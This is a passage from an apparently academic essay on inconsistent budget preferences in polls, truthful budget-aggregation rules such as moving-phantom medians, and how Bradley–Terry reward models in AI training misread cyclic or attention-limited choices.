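Two-option questions avoid decoys, but earlier questions can still affect answers to later ones. Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky demonstrated this in 1992 with car tyres. One group first saw a pair of tyres in which 20,000 extra miles of warranty cost $6, and another saw a pair in which 5,000 extra miles cost $24. Both groups then chose between a tyre with a 40,000-mile warranty for $60 and one with a 50,000-mile warranty for $75. In the first group, 43% chose the longer warranty, compared with 67% in the second. Paying $15 for 10,000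 extra miles seems expensive after the first pair and cheap after the second, an effect Simonson and Tversky called *background contrast*.

Budgets involve similar exchanges. Suppose again that a person's ideal is [40, 30, 30], and consider what she gives up in education to get more for health:

| | First budget | Second budget | Education loses | Health gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous earlier pair | [65, 25, 10] | [50, 20, 30] | 5 | 20 |
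| Poor earlier pair | [60, 30, 10] | [60, 15, 25] | 15 | 15 |
| Later pair | [60, 25, 15] | [55, 20, 25] | 5 | 10 |

If background contrast affects choices between budgets, fewer people should choose [55, 20, 25] after the generous pair than after the poor one. No formula based only on the ideal and the budget can explain such a difference, because neither has changed.

A person can have a good reason to respond this way. If she thinks the pairs show what the government could achieve, she may take a generous pair as a sign that a better deal for health is possible, and then refuse a worse one. But the polls are scored as though earlier questions had no effect on her answers.

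In a ten-question poll, participants see nine other pairs before the last question, and those pairs might affect their answer. A participant might choose A over B after one kind of pair, B over C after another, and C over A after a third. These choices form a cycle, although she might have ranked the budgets consistently if each question had come first.

The order of the questions could also affect the transitivity poll's results. The published procedure creates the three pairs of extreme budgets first and the blends afterwards, and the screenshot shows [10, 80, 10] against [80, 10, 10] right after the first attention check. Someone who has just decided where to put an extra 70 may not think hard when a later question involves only an extra 17.

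If participants saw the blends in the order the paper lists them, they saw the ones closest to their ideal first. Answers about those blends matched the extreme choices least often, which could then also be because participants had had less practice or because the contrast with the extreme budgets was still fresh. Varying the order of the groups between participants would help separate these explanations.

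### What shuffling can fix

The Israeli polls shuffled the two options within each pair, so a habit of picking the first option wouldn't favour one kind of budget. This doesn't address any effect of the order of the pairs, and the published procedures don't mention shuffling that order.

If the software shuffled the pairs, each question would come early for some participants and late for others. Practice, tiredness and background contrast would then affect all questions equally on average. The researchers could also check whether people's answers to a question depend on which pair came before it.

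But shuffling would not remove these effects from any one person's answers. Each participant would still see the pairs in a single order, and a choice changed by the previous pair would look like a slip or a change of mind. This matters because many of the main results count people with perfect records or no cycles, and these counts depend on each person's whole set of answers.

Shuffling the questions also can't change a background that everyone shares. If a poll consists mostly of extreme budgets, respondents will see mostly extreme budgets in any order. To measure the background's influence, researchers could give two groups different opening pairs and then ask both the same question. Leaving a few days between questions might also help.

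### National and municipal budgets

The Israeli polls offer some evidence on how the setting affects choices, because the researchers ran many of them in both a national and a municipal version. The basic preference for budgets closer to the ideal was similar in both, but other results were not:

| Measure | National | Municipal |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between blends that matched those between extreme budgets (overall consistency) | 78% | 92% |
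| Groups of three budgets without a cycle (transitivity) | 96% | 98% |
| Groups with the same ranking (order consistency) | 70% | 88% |
| Groups consistent with issue symmetry | 43% | 31% |
| Groups consistent with sign symmetry | 62% | 42% |
| People who favoured the same one of two issues with equal ideal amounts in all ten questions | 13 of 31 | 20 of 31 |
| Choices to spread a deviation over two years | 64% | 50% |

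Municipal participants were more consistent on some measures and less consistent on others. One explanation that fits every row is that more people in the municipal polls had a fixed order of priorities and usually gave extra money to the purpose they cared about most.

Such a person ranks the extreme budgets and their blends in the same order, and when two purposes have equal ideal amounts, she always favours the same one. She fails the sign symmetry test because reversing the gaps turns extra money for her favourite purpose into a cut, and she fails the issue symmetry test because rotating the gaps moves the extra money to other purposes. In the two-year questions, both options give each purpose the same total, so she has no reason to prefer either if she cares only about the total.

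The municipal purposes may be easier to rank than defence, education and health. Many people may easily put cultural events below schools and help for people in need. An early version of the paper supports this with results from the municipal poll on large cuts and increases. Most of the consistent participants preferred a large increase to a large cut for education, but preferred the cut for cultural events.

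Municipal participants chose the budget closer to their ideal in about 96% of single-peaked pairs. They can't have relied on priorities alone, because someone who ignored her ideal would often have chosen the farther budget. They may have used their ideal when one budget was clearly closer to it, and their priorities otherwise.

The early version suggests another explanation, that people see local budgets as less important. We can't tell from the polls which explanation is right, because the municipal version of the poll changes both the list of purposes and the level of government. A cleaner test would use education, health and welfare in both versions and change only the level of government.

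Some of these differences may also be smaller than they look. The national scores for overall and order consistency match those in a breakdown covering only 44 people. Overall consistency was 81% in the larger national sample of 76, which narrows the gap with the municipal version from 14 points to 11. The paper doesn't say how many municipal participants are behind these scores or the symmetry results. The two-year comparison is more reliable because it covers 56 people in the national version and 67 in the municipal one, and chance would rarely produce a 14-point gap in samples of that size.

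The evidence for the reversal mentioned earlier, from KL for the national budget to ℓ2 for the municipal one, is much weaker. In the national poll, 15 of the 31 participants leaned towards KL, 14 leaned towards ℓ2, and two split their answers evenly. KL led by more than one person only among the ten people who matched one of the formulas on at least eight pairs, where the split was eight to two. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in nine. The paper gives no municipal counts for this comparison.

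It does give them for ℓ1 and ℓ2. In the national poll, 18 people leaned towards ℓ2 and 9 towards ℓ1. In the municipal poll, 10 leaned towards ℓ2 and 12 towards ℓ1, while another 12 split their answers evenly. This difference could also be chance, especially as the researchers compared the two versions on more than a dozen measures, so it is too early to conclude that people measure distance differently for local and national budgets.

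### Different ballots for the same projects

A city can also change the question by changing the ballot. Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, recruited about 1,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to vote on projects in an imaginary city with 500,000 to spend. There were four elections, two with ten projects and two with twenty, and each participant used one of six ballots:

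- approve up to a fixed number of projects (*k-approval*);
- approve every project worth at least a certain amount to them;
- choose a set of projects that fits the budget (*knapsack voting*);
- rank the projects by value;
- rank them by value for money;
- divide 100 points between them.

The researchers then compared two ways of choosing the winners. The *greedy* method, used in most real elections, adds up the support for each project and funds the most popular ones that still fit the budget. The *method of equal shares* gives each voter an equal part of the budget and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it together. To see how stable the results were, they repeatedly drew 40 voters at random from each group and recorded which projects won.

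Under equal shares, the type of ballot made almost no difference. Most projects either won in nearly every draw on all six ballots or won in almost none. Under the greedy method, the winners often depended on the type of ballot.

Each voter used only one ballot, so the experiment compares groups and does not test whether individuals would have answered consistently on different ballots. The winners could stay the same even if people contradicted themselves when they switched ballots, as long as their changes cancelled out.

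The stability of equal shares may also have more to do with project costs than with voters' preferences. Fairstein and colleagues observe that the method rarely funded expensive projects, possibly because of how they converted votes into values. In each of the two small elections, the budget covers the six cheapest projects but not the seventh as well. A rule that funded the cheapest projects regardless of the votes would therefore select the same six every time. Researchers could rule out this explanation by repeating the experiment with projects that all cost the same.

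The experiment's check on individuals tested their memory. After voting, participants answered simple questions about the ballot they had completed, and earned a bonus if they got them right. An average of 58 of the roughly 75 people in each group passed. People who had ranked the projects did best, and those who had divided points did worst.

That is a concern for the Israeli polls, because dividing points is the ballot format most like typing in an ideal budget. If people soon forget how they divided their points, the ideals they type may not be very firmly held either. The task in the polls is easier, though, because it involves three to five issues instead of ten or twenty projects. A budget poll could check whether participants hold to their ideal by hiding it after they enter it and asking for it again at the end.

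Participants preferred k-approval. They completed it fastest and felt it captured their preferences best, even though it records less information than a division of points. Fairstein and colleagues suggest that people may have confused how well a ballot expressed their views with how easy it was to use. The people who used k-approval had not tried the other five ballot formats, so they had little to compare it with.

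An earlier experiment by Gerdus Benadè and colleagues (2018), with over 1,200 voters, measured how consistent preferences were across ballots. Participants chose what to take to a desert island, subject to a weight limit. Fairstein and colleagues object that one set of items may have been obviously best for survival. Different ballots could then agree because the choice was easy, and we could infer little from that about voters who have to weigh a library against a road.

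## What the findings mean for rules that combine people's budgets

A city that asks residents for their ideal budgets needs a rule to combine them into one. The simplest rule takes the average, or mean, for each issue. The result always adds up to 100 and anyone can check it, but people can move it closer to their ideal by exaggerating.

Suppose two voters divide 100 between defence and education. The first voter's ideal is [60, 40] and the second's is [20, 80]. If both report honestly, the mean is [40, 60]. If the first voter reports [100, 0] instead, the mean is [60, 40], which is her ideal. The second voter can respond by reporting [0, 100], which makes the mean [50, 50]. Neither can then do better by changing only her own report. The first voter still gets a better budget than if both had been honest, because she had more room to exaggerate.

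A rule is *truthful* if no voter can ever get a budget she prefers by misreporting her ideal, whatever the others report.

### How phantom votes remove the incentive

With two issues and an odd number of voters, no voter can gain by misreporting her preferred budget if the rule picks the median. If three voters want 20, 30 and 60 for defence, the median is 30. The voter who wants 60 can't raise it by asking for 100, and asking for less than 30 would lower it.

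With three issues, the medians may not add up to 100. If the ideals are [50, 50, 0], [50, 0, 50] and [0, 50, 50], the median for every issue is 50, and the total is 150. Freeman and colleagues solve this problem with *moving-phantom rules*. For n voters, such a rule adds n + 1 invented amounts, called phantoms, to the voters' amounts for each issue:

1. All the phantoms start at 0. They outnumber the voters, so the median for every issue is also 0.
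2. The phantoms rise on a schedule fixed in advance, which is the same for every issue. As they rise, the medians rise or stay where they are.
3. The phantoms stop when the medians add up to 100. Those medians are the budget.

In one version, the *independent markets* rule, the phantoms stay evenly spaced as they rise, with the lowest at 0. Freeman and colleagues apply it to three voters with the ideals [0, 50, 50], [50, 50, 0] and [90, 0, 10]:

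| Phantoms | Defence median | Education median | Health median | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 20, 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| 0, 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| 0, 30, 60, 90 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 130 |

In the middle row, the seven amounts for defence are 0, 0, 20, 40, 50, 60 and 90, so the median is 40. The medians in this row add up to 100, so the budget is [40, 40, 20].

The third voter wants much more spent on defence, but reporting [100, 0, 0] would not change this budget. If the rule took the mean instead, the same exaggeration would raise defence from 47 to 50.

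Other false reports do change the budget. The first voter wants 50 for health, so she might report [0, 0, 100]. If the phantoms stayed at 0, 20, 40 and 60, health would remain at 20 and education would fall from 40 to 20, which is 20 farther from her ideal. The medians would then add up to only 80, so the phantoms have to rise to 0, 25, 50 and 75, and the budget becomes [50, 25, 25]. This rise moves education and health 5 each towards her ideal but defence 10 away from it. Overall, the false report increases her total gap from 80 to 100.

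The general proof follows the same two steps. While the phantoms stay still, a false report can only push a median away from the voter's ideal or leave it where it is. Suppose these shifts add up to Y across all issues. The sum of the medians then differs from the budget by at most Y, so the medians move by at most Y altogether when the phantoms correct it. Even if all of that movement is towards her ideal, the medians end up no closer to it overall than if she had reported truthfully.

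### Where the proof needs ℓ1

The last step assumes that a point of benefit on one issue makes up for a point of damage on another. This is true for people who judge a budget by adding up its gaps from their ideal on each issue, but not for everyone. Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas (2022), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees*, note that moving-phantom rules are no longer truthful if voters may have any single-peaked preferences.

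Brandt and colleagues give an example with two voters, whose ideals are [80, 20, 0] and [80, 0, 20]. The independent markets rule chooses [60, 20, 20]. If the first voter reports [82, 18, 0], it chooses [62, 18, 20]. They use this to show that a voter with Leontief utility can gain by lying, but the same lie also works for the other formulas that the Israeli polls compared with ℓ1:

| How the first voter judges budgets | After an honest report | After the false report |
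|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 distance | 40 | 40 |
| ℓ2 distance | 28.3 | 27.0 |
| Leontief utility | 0.75 | 0.775 |
| KL divergence | 0.230 | 0.225 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.951 | 0.955 |

A voter who compares budgets by ℓ1 distance has no preference between the two results, so even a slight extra dislike of large gaps would give her a reason to lie.

The rule can also choose an *inefficient* budget, meaning that another budget would be better for someone and worse for nobody. In the example, both voters want 80 for defence, but the rule gives it only 60. If they judge budgets by adding up the gaps from their ideals, both would prefer [80, 10, 10], which is 20 from each ideal, to [60, 20, 20], which is 40 from each. But if they have Leontief utility, both prefer [60, 20, 20], because [80, 10, 10] gives each of them only half of what she wanted for one issue. We therefore can't tell from the ideals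 alone whether both voters would welcome the change.

### What each assumption guarantees

Theorists also want rules to be fair to minorities. A rule is *proportional* if, whenever each voter wants the whole budget spent on one issue, every issue's share of the budget equals its share of the voters. With six voters for defence, three for education and one for health, a proportional rule produces [60, 30, 10]. The rule that minimises total ℓ1 distance is not proportional, because if 100 people want everything for defence and 99 want everything for education, it gives defence the whole budget.

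The main results depend heavily on how voters judge budgets:

| Voters' preferences | What a rule can achieve | What no rule can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Any star-shaped preferences, two issues | Truthful, efficient and proportional | – |
| ℓ1, at least three issues and three voters | Truthful and efficient, or truthful and proportional | Truthful, efficient and proportional |
| Leontief | Truthful even for groups, efficient and proportional | – |
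| Additive (each issue has a fixed value per unit) | – | Truthful, efficient and minimally fair |
| Any quadratic preferences, at least three issues | – | Truthful without a dictator, if the possible budgets don't all lie on a line |

The two-issue result comes closest to what the polls support. The *uniform phantom rule* places the phantoms at equal intervals from 0 to 100 and takes the median of the phantoms and the voters' amounts. For the two voters at the start of this section, the phantoms for defence are 0, 50 and 100 and the voters' amounts are 20 and 60, so defence gets 50. Defence also gets 50 under the mean when both voters exaggerate as much as they can, but under the uniform phantom rule they don't have to lie to get this result.

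Brandt and colleagues prove that this is the only continuous rule that is both truthful and proportional for two issues. Under a continuous rule, small changes in the reports can't make the budget jump, which is useful when people are unsure of their exact ideal. The proof only requires preferences to be single-peaked, not to follow a particular formula, and most answers in the polls fit the single-peaked pattern.

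With three or more issues, a preference for budgets blended towards the ideal is no longer enough. In 1991, Lin Zhou proved that if voters may have any quadratic preferences, a truthful rule must let one person dictate the result, unless the budgets it can choose all lie on a line. Quadratic preferences resemble ℓ2, but they can weight issues differently and let a gap on one issue affect how much a gap on another matters. They are star-shaped when they have a single best budget. So a rule that can vary all three amounts freely is truthful for everyone with star-shaped preferences only if it is a dictatorship. A city could avoid this by fixing the health budget and asking voters only how to divide the rest between defence and education.

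If voters have ℓ1 preferences, truthful rules are possible, but none can be both efficient and proportional. The end of Brandt and colleagues' proof shows why. Suppose three voters have the ideals [50, 50, 0], [0, 100, 0] and [0, 50, 50], where the third item is health. Earlier steps establish that if the first voter falsely reports [100, 0, 0], any rule with all three properties must choose [33⅓, 50, 16⅔]. That budget is at a distance of 33⅓ from her true ideal, so an honest report must get her a budget at least as close. Any extra spending on health has to be taken from the other items, so it makes up half the distance or less, and health can get at most 16⅔. Similarly, the third voter could get [16⅔, 50, 33⅓] by falsely reporting [0, 0, 100], so when she reports honestly health must get at least 33⅓, which contradicts the limit of 16⅔.

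The researchers prove the same impossibility result for ℓ∞ and conjecture that it holds for every ℓp distance. Their theorems don't cover KL or cosine similarity, the two formulas that did best in the four-issue polls.

The most attractive guarantees assume Leontief utility. The *Nash product rule* multiplies the voters' utilities and chooses the budget with the largest product. For the ideals [80, 20, 0] and [80, 0, 20], it chooses [66.7, 16.7, 16.7], which gives each voter at least five-sixths of what she wanted for every issue. Under this rule, no group of voters can misreport in a way that helps one member without hurting another.

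The rule also satisfies *core fair share*. For example, if a third of the voters could spend a third of the money as they liked, they could not be sure of making one of them better off without making another worse off, because the rest of the money might go to issues they don't care about. Brandt and colleagues prove that this is the only continuous rule with both guarantees.

Leontief utility did worst in the polls, and the rule isn't truthful for people who judge a budget by adding up its gaps from their ideal. In this example, the first voter can reduce her total gap from 33.3 to 32.6 by reporting [78, 22, 0], which leads the rule to choose about [65.3, 18.4, 16.3].

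The impossibility for additive utilities, which Florian Brandl and colleagues proved in 2021, is less relevant to the people in the polls. The proof uses a very weak fairness condition, that for every voter, at least one project she supports should receive some money. However, it assumes additive utilities, and someone with those wants to spend the whole budget on the issue with the highest value per unit, unless there is a tie. Someone whose ideal is [40, 30, 30] doesn't usually think this way.

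### What the polls change

Each of these theorems applies only to voters with certain preferences, so the polls can't refute it by finding voters who don't have them. Freeman and colleagues' proof is correct, but a city can't cite it to promise residents that honesty is always their best strategy if many of them don't judge budgets by ℓ1.

The same is true of the negative results. If no voter in a group uses ℓ1, the impossibility result for ℓ1 doesn't rule out a good rule for that group. It still applies to a rule that has to work for any group of voters, including one in which everyone uses ℓ1.

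A rule is truthful if lying never gets a voter a budget she prefers to the one she gets by being honest. If her ranking of those two budgets changes from one day to the next, we can't say whether lying helps her. Most people in the polls had no cycles, but many changed their ranking when the budgets moved closer to their ideal, so this problem could be common.

Amster and colleagues point out that most people in a given city might use ℓ1, even though few of their participants did, and that the city could run the same polls to find out. This would be worth doing before adopting a rule because of its ℓ1 guarantee. The polls should include choices between budgets like those the rule might produce, because people may follow ℓ1 in some comparisons and not in others.

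ℓ1 may only need to be approximately right. Suppose we can measure a voter's dissatisfaction on the same scale as ℓ1 distance, and the two never differ by more than 2 points. Under a rule that is truthful for ℓ1, she can never gain more than 4 points by lying, because the approximation is off by at most 2 for the budget that results from lying and at most 2 for the one that results from reporting honestly. To gain even that much, she would usually need to know a lot about other people's reports. This is a good defence of the rule in practice, but the polls don't measure strength of preference, so we can't use them to estimate how large the errors are.

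A city may also care more about having a rule that people understand. The mean is much easier to explain than moving phantoms, and in a large election one person can hardly affect it. With 10,000 voters, changing a report for defence from 60 to 100 raises the mean by only 0.004. But exaggerating takes no effort, and it can change the budget substantially if many people do it. If half the voters want [60, 40] and half want [20, 80], exaggeration on both sides moves the mean from [40, 60] to [50, 50], as it did with two voters.

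### Mean and median voting in the laboratory

In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) tested how 120 people, mainly students at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, voted in groups of five on how to divide 100 among three projects. Each participant was assigned an ideal budget and earned more money the closer the result was to it in ℓ1 distance, so ℓ1 described their interests by design. Half the groups averaged their members' votes. The others used a *normalized median*, which takes the median for each project and scales the results to add up to 100.

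Scaling the medians to sum to 100 keeps the rule simple, but a participant can gain by misreporting her ideal. One set of ideals had medians of 10, 10 and 60, so honest voting would produce [12.5, 12.5, 75]. The first participant's ideal was [20, 20, 60]. If she reported [35, 35, 30], the medians would become 10, 10 and 30, and scaling would give her exactly what she wanted. None of the participants in this position found such a strategy.

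Under the mean rule, only 6% of votes were honest, and 36% exactly matched the strategy the researchers had predicted, which was usually to give everything to one project. Participants who didn't know the others' ideal budgets learned to exaggerate within a few rounds. About 21% of their votes were honest in the first round, but only 2% were by the fifth.

Under the normalized median, only 19% of votes were honest, even though most participants had nothing to gain from lying if the others were honest. But many dishonest votes were harmless, because a voter who already wants more than the median can usually ask for even more without changing the result. About 60% of votes, honest or not, would have been the best possible response to honest votes from everyone else. Some participants said they had "tried to irritate the others". So even a rule that never rewards lying might not collect people's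 true ideals, because it may not give them a strong reason to be honest.

The normalized median still produced better results. Participants earned an average of 39 units per round under the median, compared with 33 under the mean. When they knew each other's ideals, 89% of the median's results were efficient, compared with 65% of the mean's, but the two rules were about equally efficient when they didn't. The payment formula may have favoured the median, because earnings rose steeply near a person's ideal and the median more often matched somebody's ideal exactly. The median also did better on total ℓ1 distance, though the evidence for this was weaker.

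This is a reasonable argument for using some kind of median when small committees divide a budget. It doesn't show how moving-phantom rules would perform, or how people would vote if they had to work out their own ideal allocations.

### Which results people think are best

A rule can give people no reason to misreport their preferences and still produce budgets they think are wrong. In *What Should We Optimize in Participatory Budgeting?*, Rosenfeld and Talmon (2021) asked 215 Israeli and Polish university students to choose directly between results. Each project was funded either in full or not at all, unlike in the Israeli polls.

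In the first experiment, 100 students imagined managing a shopping mall with a grant of 10 million shekels. They saw how much each of five projects would cost and how much it would increase each store's revenue. They then chose from five sets of projects, each selected by a different rule. One rule maximised the total increase, another maximised the Nash product, and a third maximised the smallest increase for any store. The other two were newer methods designed to represent groups of voters proportionally.

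To see how the first two rules differ, suppose one set of projects would earn two stores an extra 9 million and 1 million, and another would earn them 4 million and 5 million. The first set has the larger total (10 against 9), but the second set has the larger product (20 against 9).

| Rule behind the chosen set | Israeli students | Polish students |
|---|---|---|
| Largest product | 37.1% | 40.8% |
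| Largest total | 30.7% | 29.2% |
| Best for the store that gains least | 20.5% | 17.4% |
| The two proportional methods combined | 11.7% | 11.9% |

In each group, the Nash product's lead over the total could be due to chance. When the students ranked written aims, they clearly favoured maximising total revenue. The aim meant to represent the Nash product was to balance the increases across stores. This describes it poorly, because a balanced result can have a small product if every store gains little. The difference between what the students chose and what they said could therefore come from the wording.

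A second experiment, with 80 students, tested how to measure a voter's satisfaction when ballots show only which projects she approves of. The most popular measure was the number of approved projects that receive funding. This measure accounted for 49% of choices when the rule added voters' satisfaction together and 38% when the rule multiplied it. But in the multiplication version, three measures based on cost together accounted for 56% of choices, and most students switched between measures from one question to the next.

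The five options don't seem to have influenced people's choices much. When another 35 students built their own sets of projects, at most 5% of their answers were affordable sets that none of the tested rules had produced.

These results give some support to the Nash product as a way to balance different people's interests, but not to Leontief utility. The students knew how much money each store would gain and could multiply those amounts, but for a national budget, someone first has to decide which numbers to multiply. The support is also limited to the experiment's cases, which Rosenfeld and Talmon selected because all five rules disagreed. In randomly generated cases, each pair of rules disagreed only 19% to 42% of the time.

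### Majorities can cycle when nobody does

A city could skip these rules and hold majority votes between pairs of budgets. But then the group's choices can form a cycle even if every voter is perfectly consistent. Suppose one voter wants everything for defence, another wants everything for education and a third wants everything for health:

| Budget | Defence voter | Education voter | Health voter |
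|---|---|---|---|
| X = [60, 40, 0] | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Y = [0, 60, 40] | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Z = [40, 0, 60] | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |

The defence and education voters prefer X to Z. The defence and health voters prefer Z to Y, and the education and health voters prefer Y to X. Each budget therefore loses to another by two votes to one. All five distance formulas from the polls give the same three rankings, so the cycle doesn't depend on which formula we use.

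Compromising on an even split doesn't end the cycle, because the even split loses to X, which gives more to both defence and education. These voters can defeat any budget by taking money from one issue and sharing it between the other two. If a council settles its budget through a series of votes like these, the result may depend on which proposals come up and in what order.

The same thing can happen when researchers pool answers to a poll. Most participants may choose X over Z, most Z over Y and most Y over X, even if every participant is consistent, so these majorities alone are not evidence that anyone is inconsistent. Consistent people can produce them as long as the three percentages add up to no more than 200%. This limit comes from the triangle inequality for mixtures of rankings, which applies to a group just as it does to one person who changes her mind.

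Larger percentages would be evidence of individual cycles. If the same people answer all three questions and each majority is 70%, the total is 210%, so at least 10% of them must have given cyclical answers. A smaller total doesn't rule out cycles, so researchers still have to check each person's answers separately, as Amster and colleagues did.

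## Inferring a person's values from inconsistent comparisons

An analyst who finds a cycle in someone's choices still has to infer what that person wants. AI developers face this problem on a large scale because they train their systems on people's choices between pairs of answers. Their standard method gives each answer a single score, so it cannot represent a cycle.

### Turning choices into scores

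Under the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, the chance that a person chooses A over B depends only on the difference between their scores, r_A and r_B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

The chance of choosing A is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A's score is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. Like Thurstone's model, this one predicts more mistakes between options of similar value.

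In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then train a *reward model* to score answers so that the differences in score predict these choices, and train the AI system to produce answers that score highly. They use the scores as a proxy for what people want, even for answers that nobody has compared.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes a case in which the model fits exactly. A developer draws the winning and losing answers independently, for example by pairing a strong system's answers with a weak system's and always labelling the strong system's answer the winner. An answer that is three times as common among the winners as among the losers then has a score of ln 3, or about 1.1.

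Real choices may not fit any set of scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training then optimizes for the scores whose predictions are closest to the actual choice probabilities, as measured by KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The inferred scores therefore depend on which pairs the researchers asked about, as well as on what people prefer.

### A cycle that looks like indifference

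Suppose one person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each 60% of the time. If she answers each question 100 times, every option wins 60 times against one rival and 40 times against the other, for a total of 100 wins. When all pairs appear equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their total wins, so it gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. The model therefore treats her stable pattern as indifference, with the same scores it would give if she had flipped a coin each time.

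No other scores would fit her choices exactly. In an exact fit, the log odds of each choice, ln(P/(1 − P)), equal the difference between the two options' scores. Her log odds are ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 at each step of the cycle, for a total of 1.22, but r_A − r_B, r_B − r_C and r_C − r_A must add up to zero. Xing (2026) generalizes this into a test in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*. Scores can reproduce a set of choice probabilities only if the log odds add up to zero around every loop of options.

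The test needs many answers per pair, and the Israeli polls had only one. With 100 answers per pair, 180 of the person's 300 answers follow the cycle, and someone flipping a coin would produce an imbalance at least that large, in either direction, less than once in a thousand times. With ten answers per pair, 18 of 30 follow it, and coin flips would produce an imbalance at least that large more than a third of the time.

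Asking about one pair more often than the others can also turn the cycle into a ranking. Suppose the researchers ask about A and B 200 times and about the other two pairs 100 times each, and the person behaves as before. The fitted scores now put A first, C second and B last. The model predicts that she will choose A over C 52% of the time, but she does so 40% of the time.

The fitted ranking can be wrong even when a person's majority choices don't form a cycle. Xing gives an example in which a person values A most and C least, but notices some differences more easily than others. In round numbers, the person chooses A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. If each pair is shown 100 times, A wins 120 times, B wins 128 times and C wins 52 times. The model therefore ranks B above A, even though the person usually chooses the option they value more in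 every pair.

A choice can be close to 50–50 because the options are about equally good, or because the difference between them is large but hard to see. A person might split her answers between two budgets because she has no preference, or because she doesn't realise that one of them would close a hospital. Bradley–Terry scores don't distinguish between these cases, and neither would collecting more answers of the same kind.

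### Five ways to read one answer

The earlier participant with the ideal [20, 40, 40] chose [10, 10, 80] over [80, 10, 10]. Near the ideal, the same participant chose [35, 32, 33] over [18, 32, 50], which gave the extra money to defence instead of health. This inconsistency has several possible explanations, which call for different responses.

| Explanation | What would probably happen if we asked again | What the analyst should do |
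|---|---|---|
| They clicked the wrong option | They would usually choose [18, 32, 50] | Allow for slips, or let them correct the answer |
| They saw almost no difference | They would choose each about half the time | Treat the two budgets as roughly equal |
| They had not formed a view | Their answers would change at first and might settle | Give them information and practice before asking |
| Earlier questions affected them | The answer would depend on what came before | Vary the order, and decide which setting should count |
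| The formula is wrong | They would choose [35, 32, 33] again | Try a formula that allows for the change |

Someone who hasn't formed a view can look indifferent, but treating them as indifferent would be a mistake. An indifferent person loses little whichever budget the government picks, while someone who hasn't yet thought about the consequences might later care a great deal.

A wrong formula can also make sensible people look careless. Suppose someone's ideal is [40, 30, 30], and she minds gaps in health three times as much as other gaps. She prefers [52, 24, 24] to [40, 40, 20] because her weighted gaps total 36 for the first and 40 for the second. The ℓ1 distances are 24 and 20, so an analyst who assumes ℓ1 would count her choice as a mistake every time, even if she gave the same answer ten times.

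She could rank all 231 budgets this way without contradicting herself, so she isn't being irrational. The same may be true of many participants in the polls by Amster and colleagues whose choices didn't exactly follow any of the five formulas. An analyst who treated their answers as mistakes and changed them to fit ℓ1 would replace their priorities with a theorist's assumption.

### Finding a ranking anyway

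Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester proposed in 2015 that we choose the ranking that requires the fewest changes to a person's choices. Suppose someone answers three questions ten times each. She chooses A over B nine times, B over C seven times and C over A six times. We can count how many of her 30 answers each possible ranking contradicts:

| Ranking | A and B | B and C | A and C | Total reversals |
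|---|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | 1 | 3 | 6 | **10** |
| C > A > B | 1 | 7 | 4 | 12 |
| A > C > B | 1 | 7 | 6 | 14 |
| B > C > A | 9 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| B > A > C | 9 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| C > B > A | 9 | 7 | 4 | 20 |

The best ranking is A > B > C, with ten reversals. For choices from larger sets, the method counts how many better options the person passed over, so choosing the worst of three counts as two reversals. The smallest total across all rankings also measures how inconsistent the person's choices are.

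The Bradley–Terry model produces a different ranking from the same answers. A wins 13 times, C wins nine and B wins eight, so the model ranks C above B, although she chose B over C seven times out of ten.

The two methods disagree because they make different assumptions about mistakes. If every answer has the same chance, below one half, of being a slip, the ranking with the fewest reversals is the most likely one. Bradley–Terry instead assumes that slips are more common between options of similar value. Her 30 answers are only about twice as likely under the best constant-slip model as under the best Bradley–Terry model, so they are weak evidence for choosing between the two.

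In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel suggested a more cautious approach, which counts A as better than B for a person only if she never chooses B when A is available. This avoids deciding which of two conflicting answers is the mistake, but it can leave very few options ranked. In the example, the person contradicted herself at least once on every pair, so we couldn't rank any of the options.

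With only one answer per pair, the rule has the opposite problem. If a person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, the cycle remains because she has never reversed any of these choices. Bernheim and Rangel avoid this by assuming that we also know what she would choose from all three. If she picks A, she has chosen it when C was available, so we can no longer say that C is better than A. That leaves A above B and B above C. Asking each participant with a cycle one extra question would therefore make the rule usable in a budget poll.

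They would also let an analyst discard a choice given separate evidence that the person misunderstood the options. A failed attention check might count as such evidence, but a conflict between the choice and the analyst's preferred formula should not.

Repeating questions can help with any of these methods, as the retests on public goods showed, but how carefully people answer also matters. Xing calculates that when attention is low, the number of answers needed to tell which of two options is better grows with the inverse square of attention. If the real difference between the options has half as much effect on people's choices, we need about four times as many answers. It may therefore be better to ask fewer questions and explain the consequences of each budget.

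### Separating preferences from mistakes

All these methods assume something about how people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that we can't avoid such assumptions by watching people for longer. They divide a person into a *reward function*, which describes what she wants, and a *planner*, which includes all her biases and turns her wants into actions, the only thing we observe.

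Suppose a person always chooses the budget closer to [40, 30, 30]. Here are some explanations:

- She wants a budget close to [40, 30, 30] and chooses well.
- She wants a budget as far from it as possible and always chooses badly.
- She doesn't care about budgets and follows a fixed habit of clicking on the closer one.

All three predict the same answer to every question, so observing more choices cannot show which is right. For any set of actions and any reward function, some planner would produce those actions from that reward function.

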